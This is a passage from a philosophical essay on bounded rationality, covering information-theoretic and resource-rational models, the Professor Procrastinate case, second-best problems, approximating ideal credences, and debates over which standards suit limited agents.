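At b = 0 this is 50%, at b = 1 it is 73%, and at b = 5 it is 99%. Mistakes are more common when the options are close in value. If they are worth 1 and 0.9, someone with b = 5 chooses the better one only 62% of the time. The optimal model in the spider experiments also included this kind of noise. Without it, the model would have assigned probability zero to any click that departed from the best strategy.

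The formula can serve simply as a convenient description of error, but Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, derive it from a limit on deliberation. An agent begins with a probability Q(x) of choosing each option x without further thought. Deliberation changes these probabilities to P(x), and the bigger the change, the more information the agent has to process. The agent's choice probabilities maximize

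Σₓ P(x) · u(x) − (1/b) · Σₓ P(x) · log[P(x) / Q(x)]

The first sum is expected utility. The second measures the information used, and each unit of information subtracts 1/b units of utility, so a higher b means a smaller subtraction. The solution makes P(x) proportional to Q(x) · exp(b · u(x)), which gives the formula above if the agent starts with no preference.

Suppose the options are again worth 1 and 0, and the agent starts at 50% for each. This table gives the expected utility left after paying for information:

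| Chance of choosing the better option | Net value at b = 1 | Net value at b = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 73% | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| 99.3% | 0.34 | 0.86 |
| 100% | 0.31 | 0.86 |

At b = 1, an agent that always chose correctly would do worse than one that chose at random, because certainty requires 0.69 units of information and saves only half a unit of utility.

An agent can produce these probabilities without calculating them. It picks an option at random and accepts it with probability exp(b · (u − u*)), where u* is the highest utility available. If it rejects the option, it picks again. In the example, it always accepts the better option when it picks it. When it picks the worse one, it accepts it 37% of the time at b = 1 and less than 1% of the time at b = 5. On average, it considers 1.5 options at b = 1 and about 2 at b = 5. This is close to Simon's satisficing, with a randomly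 varying standard for what is good enough.

Ortega and colleagues also use the theory to avoid the regress of deciding how to decide. On their account, the agent just tries to maximize utility until something interrupts it. Only an outside observer describes the result as a trade-off between gaining utility and limiting information processing.

The theory is elegant, but it combines every limit on an agent's thinking, whether time, memory or energy, into one number, b. This number also has no meaning without a scale for utility. Someone who chooses an option 73% of the time might value the options at 1 and 0 with b = 1, or at 0.2 and 0 with b = 5. The first set of values describes someone who cares more about the choice but makes it less carefully.

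### Resource-rational analysis

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, combine ideas like these into a general method for studying the mind. Their starting point is that infinitely many mental processes could produce the same behavior, so psychologists need some way to narrow the search. They look for the process that makes the best use of limited resources, which is Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality applied to people. The spider experiments illustrate the steps:

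1. Describe the problem that the person has to solve. The player has to find a route with a high score.
2. Specify the mental operations available and what each one costs. The player can reveal one number at a time, at a cost of λ.
3. Find the strategy with the best results after subtracting these costs.
4. Compare its predictions with what people do.
5. If they differ, revise the assumptions in the first two steps and repeat the process. After seeing that people tended to plan forward, the researchers added a bias toward doing so, and the predictions improved considerably.

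The main criticism of the method concerns step 5. If researchers can add a penalty to the model whenever a prediction fails, they can make almost any behavior look optimal. They could say that a player who never clicks must have a λ above 3.75, and that one who reveals everything must have a λ of about zero. If another player clicks only on circles in the left half of the web, they could suppose that looking right takes effort. Ortega and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that, for any pattern of behavior, someone can construct a goal that it maximizes.

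Critics add that errors in belief and errors in choice can be hard to separate. People tend to give too little weight to probabilities that an experimenter has told them. They may be choosing perfectly from a distorted idea of the probabilities, or choosing badly from a more accurate one. One proposed remedy is to fix every number in the model before looking at people's choices, but few studies do this. Critics also question whether limited resources can explain why members of a doomsday cult sometimes believe more strongly after the predicted date has passed.

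The best reply is that researchers can restrict the costs. In the spider experiments, one value of λ per person had to account for both the order of the clicks and the decision to stop, including in rounds not used to choose that value. The fourth experiment also supported the bias toward planning forward. In it, 93 people planned road trips and typed in city names to see hotel prices. The optimal model with this bias predicted their searches better than any rival, but without the bias it predicted them less well than a simple search rule.

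Researchers can also set or measure the penalty for planning. *Have I done enough planning or should I plan more?* (2022) describes a version of the task that charges some people a high fee per click and others a low one, so researchers can't explain frequent clicking by assuming that clicks are cheap. Russek and colleagues' measurement of lost winning chances serves the same purpose in chess. These studies answer the criticism much better than studies in which researchers choose the penalty after seeing the behavior, though even a known fee doesn't include the effort of thinking about what a click reveals.

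A successful prediction doesn't prove that people ought to think this way. Colombo (2020), in *Resource-rationality as a normative standard of human rationality*, accepts the method as a way to study the mind but finds it unconvincing as a standard of rationality. Lieder and Griffiths (2020) reply to Colombo and other commentators by emphasizing the method's scientific uses, such as explaining why people think differently from one another, why their thinking changes over time, and how it could improve. Those uses don't depend on settling what rationality requires.

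### Two descriptions of the same diner

Even a model that predicts every choice a person makes may not determine what that person values. Aronowitz's *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent* describes a diner who slightly prefers eggplant to Xi'an noodles. The diner then sees Lanzhou noodles on the menu, which are similar to the Xi'an noodles but less tasty, and orders the Xi'an noodles instead of the eggplant. Experiments have found many reversals like this. They seem irrational because an option the diner won't choose shouldn't change the ranking of the other two.

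In a 2016 model by Howes and colleagues, the reversal is reasonable. The diner has fixed, consistent preferences but can estimate them only from unreliable samples. If the Xi'an noodles seem clearly better than another dish, that is some evidence that they are good, so it makes sense to take the comparison into account. The model's diner sometimes acts against their own preferences because they don't know exactly what those preferences are.

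Aronowitz compares this with a second model, adapted from Icard's work, which keeps the mathematics and changes only the labels. The diner's preferences are the tendency to produce certain samples, with no hidden ranking behind them. Icard's analogy is a board of pegs that scatters falling balls into a bell curve, although the curve isn't stored anywhere in the board. In this model, the diner always acts on their preferences, but those preferences change with the menu.

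The two models predict exactly the same choices but differ in how they explain the diner's rationality. In the first, the diner's current estimates contain errors about a fixed value. The second has no fixed value, so an estimate can't be divided in the usual way into the right answer and an error.

Aronowitz doubts that the obvious kinds of evidence could settle whether people's choices come from a hidden ranking or only a tendency. Decision theory specifies what an ideal agent chooses, but not which of its parts are its preferences. Brain scans can't settle the question until someone explains what would count as a preference in the brain. A hidden ranking is the simpler explanation if people are almost perfectly consistent, and a tendency is simpler if their choices vary wildly, but most people are somewhere in between.

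We have no independent measure of how much a diner should enjoy eggplant. The problem is less serious in the spider's web, where the experimenter decides how many points each circle is worth. If we assume players want points, we can calculate the best route and measure how far they fall short of it.

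## Professor Procrastinate: should a limited agent imitate an ideal one?

A standard example in ethics shows why it can be bad advice to tell a limited agent to find out what an ideal agent would do and come as close to it as possible. The spider's web makes this advice seem natural, because a computer could work out the best strategy there and people came fairly close to it.

*Oughts, options, and actualism* (Jackson and Pargetter, 1986) describes Professor Procrastinate, whom an editor invites to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has the time. Ideally, he would say yes and write the review. But if he says yes, he will keep putting it off and never write it, which is worse than declining so that the editor can ask someone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) credits the first version of the case to Holly Smith in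 1978.

Suppose a written review is worth 10, declining is worth 0, and accepting without writing is worth −10. The professor knows his own habits and puts the chance that he would write the review at 0.2. Accepting is then worth

0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−10) = −6

so he should decline. Accepting would be the better choice only if he were more than 50% likely to write. An ideal agent in the same job would accept and then write the review.

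### What he would do and what he could do

In the original case, it is a fact that the professor wouldn't write the review if he accepted. Philosophers called actualists say he should therefore decline. Possibilists say he should accept, because accepting and then writing the review is the best course of action open to him. Only his own later choices would stop him from writing it, and possibilists think laziness shouldn't excuse a person from a duty. A third position, *Probabilism*, is meant to allow for an open future, in which there may not yet be a fact about what he would freely do.

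The main objection to possibilism is that following it can lead to the worst outcome. If an unwritten review were worth −1,000, possibilism would still require the professor to accept. Possibilists reply that he has an unconditional obligation to accept and write, and a conditional obligation to decline, given that he won't write. They can also agree that a friend should advise him to decline. Fred Feldman argued in 1986 that the best advice is sometimes false. If a child always does the opposite of what we say, and lives depend on the child turning right, we shouldn't say "turn right".

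This reply is harder to accept when only the agent's own interests are at stake. In an example by Christopher Woodard, Smith would benefit from a trip but is afraid of flying, and wouldn't board the plane if he bought a ticket. Buying the ticket seems foolish, even though buying it and boarding would be best for him.

Actualism has a different problem. Declining is better than what would happen if the professor accepted, so he ought to decline. But accepting and writing is better than declining, so he ought to do that as well, and he can't do both. Jackson and Pargetter hold that no ethical theory should make it impossible for people to do everything they ought. Their answer, quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), is that he ought to decline only because he wouldn't write. If he did accept and write, he would have had no obligation to decline. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism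 Dispute* (2009) explains that they also separate how we evaluate options from which options we compare. To decide whether he ought to say yes, we compare saying yes with saying no. Whether he ought to say yes and then write is a separate question with its own alternatives.

Others, including Timmerman, distinguish two kinds of "ought". The practical one takes a person's failings into account, and may require them to do something wrong now to keep themselves from doing something worse later.

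The most important consideration for a professor who has to answer the editor today is how much control he has now over what he does later. Smith suggested in 1978 that a person is able to do something later if they would do it, provided they wanted to now. If the professor would write after making a firm resolution today, he should make the resolution and accept the editor's request. If no resolution he can make today would work, he should treat his future laziness as a fact to plan around. Ann treated her own later mistakes this way when she avoided looking at a free coin toss because she might commit the gambler's fallacy.

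He may also be able to raise his chance of writing by working with a co-author. If that would raise it to 0.8, accepting would be worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. He should then find a co-author unless the arrangement's drawbacks amount to more than 6.

### Copying half of a good plan

The ideal agent's plan has two parts, accepting and writing. This table counts how many of them the professor copies:

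| What the professor does | Parts of the ideal plan he copies | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Declines and doesn't write | 0 | 0 |
| Accepts and doesn't write | 1 | −10 |
| Accepts and writes | 2 | 10 |

Copying one part is worse than copying neither, because accepting is valuable only if he also writes.

Economists call this the problem of the second best. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in 1956 that when an economy can't meet one of the conditions for the best possible outcome, meeting all the others may no longer be desirable. Suppose a factory pollutes a river and is also a monopoly, so it produces less than competing firms would. An ideal economy would have neither pollution nor monopoly. But if the government can't control the pollution, breaking up the monopoly may do harm, because competing firms would produce more and pollute more.

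The hurried doctor is in a similar position. A doctor with time to analyze the trials would never prescribe drug B, but if the hurried doctor also ruled out B, she would have to guess between A and C.

Partial copying is safer when each part helps whether or not the agent does the rest. Someone who follows two of a doctor's ten suggestions will usually gain something. So before copying part of an ideal policy, an agent needs some idea of whether that part's benefit depends on the others.

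### Moving credences toward the ideal

The same difficulty affects beliefs. Staffel (2017), in *Should I Pretend I'm Perfect?*, finds that non-ideal agents don't always get the best results by forming new credences the way ideal agents do.

An ideal agent starts with reasonable credences and updates them by conditionalization. Under a rule in Jennifer Carr's *Why Ideal Epistemology?* (2022), someone who started with unreasonable credences should instead adopt the credences that a reasonable starting point and all the evidence would have led to. Say a man begins 90% sure of a conspiracy theory and then finds evidence that is nine times as likely if the theory is false as if it is true. Conditionalization would leave him at 50%. If a reasonable starting credence was 1%, he should now be at about 0.1%. He can get there only by departing from conditionalization, because his starting credence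 was unreasonable.

Still, in *Unsettled Thoughts*, Staffel (2018) argues that it is better to be less irrational, because less irrational credences are generally more accurate and better at guiding action. She thinks having coherent credences is more like learning a language, where getting closer to the ideal brings more of the benefit, than like competing for a dream job that only one candidate can get.

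Konek summarizes the result behind this view in *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*. If someone's credences are incoherent, at least one way of nudging them toward coherence is guaranteed to make them more accurate and to reduce the sure loss a bookmaker could inflict. Suppose a person has a credence of 0.8 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.6 that it won't. The table shows some ways to change these numbers. The Brier scores are totals for the two claims, and lower is better. The last column is the sure loss from buying a $1 ticket on each claim at a price equal to the credence.

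| Credence in rain | Credence in no rain | Brier score if it rains | Brier score if it doesn't | Sure loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.80 | $0.40 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.74 | $0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 | $0 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.32 | $0 |

Lowering both credences by the same amount improves the score whether or not it rains, and even going halfway helps. The credences in the last row are also fully coherent, but if it rains they score much worse than the original ones. So the guarantee applies only to some ways of becoming more coherent.

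Konek thinks the argument needs a small change, because it relies on plausible measures of accuracy but has no equally good measure of practical value. This seems right, since few people ever meet a bookmaker who exploits their incoherence, and the size of the sure loss is therefore a poor guide to how well their decisions will turn out.

Staffel's general method is to identify what makes the ideal valuable, then choose a measure of distance on which getting closer brings more of that value. The professor's case shows why the choice of measure matters. If we measure closeness in the natural way, by counting the parts of the ideal he copies, he can get closer without gaining more of that value. Even with a good measure, a limited agent may not be able to work out how to get closer. This is easy with two credences, but with hundreds of related ones, the agent may know that an improvement exists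 without being able to find it.

### The ideal as a measure of real reasoning

Some defenders of ideal rationality don't recommend imitating it. They compare the ideal reasoner to a Carnot engine, a theoretical heat engine that nobody can build but whose efficiency no real engine can exceed. Between a boiler at 600 kelvin and surroundings at 300 kelvin, for example, no engine can convert more than 1 − 300/600, or 50%, of the heat it absorbs into work. Likewise, no reasoner can get more out of its evidence than an ideal one would, and real reasoning works to the extent that it approximates ideal reasoning.

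An unreachable ideal can still be useful: the Carnot limit tells an engineer whose engine is 45% efficient that there is little left to gain. But an engine reaches that limit only by running infinitely slowly, so it delivers no power. In a simple model of engines that have to run at a useful speed, the one that delivers the most power between these two temperatures is only about 29% efficient. Someone who needs to pump out a flooded mine should therefore not choose the engine closest to the ideal. A chess player with a clock faces much the same tradeoff between the quality of a move and the time it takes to find it.

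The philosopher Paul Weirich brings the ideal closer to real agents by removing its idealizations one at a time. He keeps utility maximization as a standard for evaluating decisions, not as a procedure for making them, and adjusts the standard for each assumption he drops. His generalized versions cover agents whose credences and utilities are incomplete, agents who are imperfectly rational in other ways, and cases where the comparison between options is unstable, as it was for the man in Damascus. This shows which assumption each part of the theory depends on. But the second-best problem suggests that an agent that falls short in two ways at once may need something other than the two separate adjustments combined.

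### Standards that a limited agent can meet

A more radical proposal is to look for norms that bounded agents can satisfy in full. One reason is that an agent can't measure its distance from ideal behavior without working out what ideal behavior would be, which it can't do. Another is that the ideal often provides no way to repair a mistake. Suppose someone values a prospect at 4.2, then divides it into two parts and values them at 1.1 and 3.4, for a total of 4.5. The theory rules out this inconsistency but doesn't specify which figures to change. Most people would trust the more detailed valuation and move to 4.5, and a theory for limited agents should explain when they are right to do so.

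Supporters of this approach point out that a good account of approximation can become more useful than the ideal it started from. Logical inductors approach coherent probabilities in the limit, but much of the theory's interest is in how their prices behave before then. Similarly, in game theory, everyone driving on the left and everyone driving on the right are both equilibria, because nobody has a reason to switch. Assuming that all the drivers are rational doesn't determine which equilibrium they will reach. A theory of how drivers learn from experience might, and it would also describe what they do before they settle on a side.

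Computer scientists already think this way about sorting. When they call a sorting algorithm optimal, they mean that no algorithm can beat it by more than a constant factor, and real programs meet this standard. But agents can't always do without the ideal. An agent that has to give up some of one thing to get more of another still seems to need something like probabilities to decide whether the trade is worthwhile.

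In *Rational decision-making in resource-bounded agents*, the philosopher John Pollock argues that agents should choose plans and act on them, but that they can't aim to find optimal plans. One obstacle is that plans can't be compared simply by their expected values. The professor's plan to review a book may be worth 10 and his plan to visit his sister 6, but this is no reason to skip the visit if he has time for both. Only plans that cover everything he will ever do could be compared this way, and those are far too large for anyone to construct. Pollock's alternative, "locally global planning", is to keep one overall plan and improve it piece by piece. The professor should add the review if it improves his overall plan, taking into account his teaching, his family and his record with deadlines, whether or not the result is the best possible plan.

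The philosophers Yoaav Isaacs and Benjamin Levinstein drop Pollock's assumption that agents know what they believe and what they can do. They argue that people identify their own credences, utilities and options only imperfectly, so they can't reliably tell what decision theory prescribes for them. They propose that an agent should maximize expected utility conditional on its actual decision situation, even if it is unsure what that situation is.

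Suppose the professor can't tell whether he is 80% or 30% confident that the book will interest him, and thinks the two are equally likely. In cases like this, he writes the review 70% of the time when he is 80% confident and 20% of the time when he is 30% confident. If he averages over his uncertainty, he puts his chance of writing it at 45%, so accepting is worth −1 and he should always decline. On Isaacs and Levinstein's proposal, he should accept if he is in fact 80% confident, which is worth 4, and decline if he isn't. This policy is worth 2 on average.

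The proposal makes the right choice depend on something the professor can't reliably detect, which may seem unfair. The usual theory does the same, since it requires him to act on his credences whether or not he can identify them. People can also respond to their own confidence without being able to put a number on it, for instance by replying to some invitations more eagerly than others. Still, the proposal is better suited to assessing or designing an agent than to advising one, because telling the professor to "accept if you're really 80% confident" won't help if he can't tell whether he is.

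### Does the ideal come first?

*Why Ideal Epistemology?* defends the study of ideal belief without claiming that people can achieve it. Carr argues that ideal and non-ideal evaluations rank states of belief in the same order but hold different circumstances fixed. She compares this to a case where Kerry ought to return her library books by 6:00, but it is 5:40 and she is an hour away. Given that, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. The two claims don't conflict, because the second takes more as given. We can say something similar about the professor. He ought to accept and write, but given that he won't write, he ought to decline.

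Carr also concedes that getting closer to the ideal isn't always an improvement. She still gives the ideal priority, because only ideal evaluations are what she calls "normatively robust", meaning that they don't depend on convention or on an arbitrary choice of context. People can't learn or check every rule of inference, so communities have to settle on a small set of acceptable ones, and several sets would serve equally well. For instance, most people would call it irrational to jump straight from the basic axioms of arithmetic to a difficult theorem, even though the theorem follows. Carr thinks this verdict reflects a convention, and that an ideal reasoner may use every valid rule.

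She also argues that there is no privileged list of limits to hold fixed. We usually excuse people for limited memories but not for being overconfident about their driving, though both may be hard to change.

Thorstad (2023), in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, answers both arguments. He argues that theories of bounded rationality don't have to rely on convention, since we can judge ways of thinking by how accurate or valuable their results are. To settle which limits count, he proposes holding fixed an agent's cognitive architecture, the features of its mind that stay constant over time and across tasks. This includes the capacity of someone's working memory, but not its current contents. It also excludes overconfidence, because people with the same architecture can form more accurate opinions of their driving.

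The distinction helps us decide what to excuse, but the professor's case suggests that it can't settle everything. His procrastination is presumably not part of his architecture, so we can criticize him for not writing. Yet he has to take it as given when he decides whether to accept. Carr is therefore right that what we hold fixed varies with the question. That doesn't make the choice arbitrary, because once we know whether we are judging the acceptance or the failure to write, it is fairly clear what to take as given.

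Thorstad also distinguishes two kinds of ideal. One describes a perfect state, and we ask how much of it to require of ordinary people. The other is a standard that applies directly to what people do, such as "use the most accurate method available to you". A limited agent can fully meet the second kind, and can do so without making the professor's mistake, because meeting it doesn't involve copying parts of a perfect agent's behavior.

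*Robustness and the Distinctive Properties of Epistemic Ideals* (2026) uses Carr's own requirement to object to her view. It argues that if we want robust norms, we have to check that results about ideal believers also hold in other contexts, which we can't do with idealized theory alone.

### Rational thinking, irrational acts

If limited agents have their own standard, we need to know what it applies to. One of Thorstad's two paradoxes, the regress of deciding how to decide, came up earlier. The other is that rational ways of thinking can lead to acts that seem irrational, as when the hotel guest passed over an excellent room. The economist Frank Knight accepted this in 1921, writing that "the rational thing to do is to be irrational" sometimes.

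Most people who study bounded rationality avoid the paradox by saying that an act is rational if it results from rational deliberation. Thorstad objects with a well-known puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many intelligent people quickly answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. There is evidence that they notice the risk of error, and it may be sensible not to double-check every question that looks easy. But if someone bets on 10 cents, it seems wrong to call the bet rational just because their policy about when to double-check was rational.

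Another response is to lower the standard, so that an act is rational if it is good enough. The philosopher Michael Slote defended a view like this with the example of someone who sells a house for a satisfactory price, even though they could have had more money with no delay or added risk. Thorstad finds it hard to see how turning down free money could be rational, since the seller could at least give it to charity. Slote's satisficing differs from Simon's, in which the seller stops looking because further search takes time and effort.

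Thorstad treats this paradox like the regress. He assesses each level separately, so a rational way of deciding can still lead to an irrational act. He adds that how someone deliberated usually deserves at least as much attention as what they did. In his example, a mother is so busy finding money for food and bills that she borrows too much, and her family loses its home. Borrowing so much was a mistake, but she was using her limited attention as well as she could. Whether it is fair to leave her homeless may depend on which of these facts we emphasize.

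This keeps useful distinctions, but "irrational" is a harsh word for some of the acts it covers. If we judge acts by exact expected utility, the hurried doctor acts irrationally when she prescribes drug B, though no better choice was available to anyone with ten minutes and her information. Calling her act "not the best" would be accurate without suggesting that she should have done something else.

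### What counts as performing well

All the limited standards so far depend on some idea of good results. In *Winning isn't enough*, Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) argue that choosing whichever methods perform best gives very little guidance, although many people think it lets them avoid philosophical disputes about rationality. They argue that performance is hard to define without assuming what we are trying to find out, and they consider four definitions of it.

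One test is whether the agent avoids dominated strategies, meaning plans certain to turn out worse than some alternative. Declining passes this test, but so does accepting, since the professor might write the review. Dutch book arguments and similar ones show that an agent that avoids such plans behaves *as if* it had some set of credences and utilities, but not which credences it should have. A professor who has left reviews unwritten for years but is 90% sure he will write this one also passes.

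Good performance in the long run is more demanding. Logical inductors and bounded rational inductive agents have this kind of guarantee, but it assumes the agent can keep trying and learn from the results. Clifton and DiGiovanni, who work on AI safety, are concerned with decisions that might contribute to a catastrophe. Nobody can make such a decision many times and keep whichever method worked best, and the outcomes they care about most haven't been observed.

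People also defend methods by their track record, which requires a reason to expect that what worked before will work again. Suppose the professor has accepted ten invitations and written two reviews. That suggests a chance of 0.2, but if those two reviews were of the only short books, and the new book is short, he may be much more likely to write this time. The record doesn't determine which past cases are relevant, so he has to rely on a view about why he procrastinates. If he defends that view by its track record, he again has to decide which past cases are relevant.

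The last definition is agreement with our intuitions about which choices are sensible. Clifton and DiGiovanni answer that if we judge acts by their consequences, an intuition matters only as evidence about consequences. This is a fair warning about decisions with effects far in the future, but it is less of a problem for cases like the miners, where anyone can check the intuitive answer by calculating the expected number of lives saved.

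Their criticism also applies to comparisons between theories of choice. In Newcomb's problem, the agent with the least regret isn't the one that earns the most, so we can't settle which theory is right by choosing the one that wins. Bounded optimality has the same difficulty. An agent can run the best program without calculating any exact expected utilities, but the program is best because of its own exact expected utility.

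Clifton and DiGiovanni conclude that we also need principles that we accept for reasons other than performance. Their examples include preferring simpler hypotheses, giving more weight to hypotheses that fit the evidence, and deferring to people who know more. When such principles don't determine an answer, they favor suspending judgment, for example by using a range of credences instead of a single one.

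Suppose the professor's evidence supports only the claim that his chance of writing is between 0.3 and 0.6. Accepting is then worth somewhere between −4 and 2, so his evidence doesn't settle whether it is better than declining. This may accurately describe what he knows, but he still has to act. If the editor treats silence as a refusal, suspending judgment for long enough has the same result as declining.
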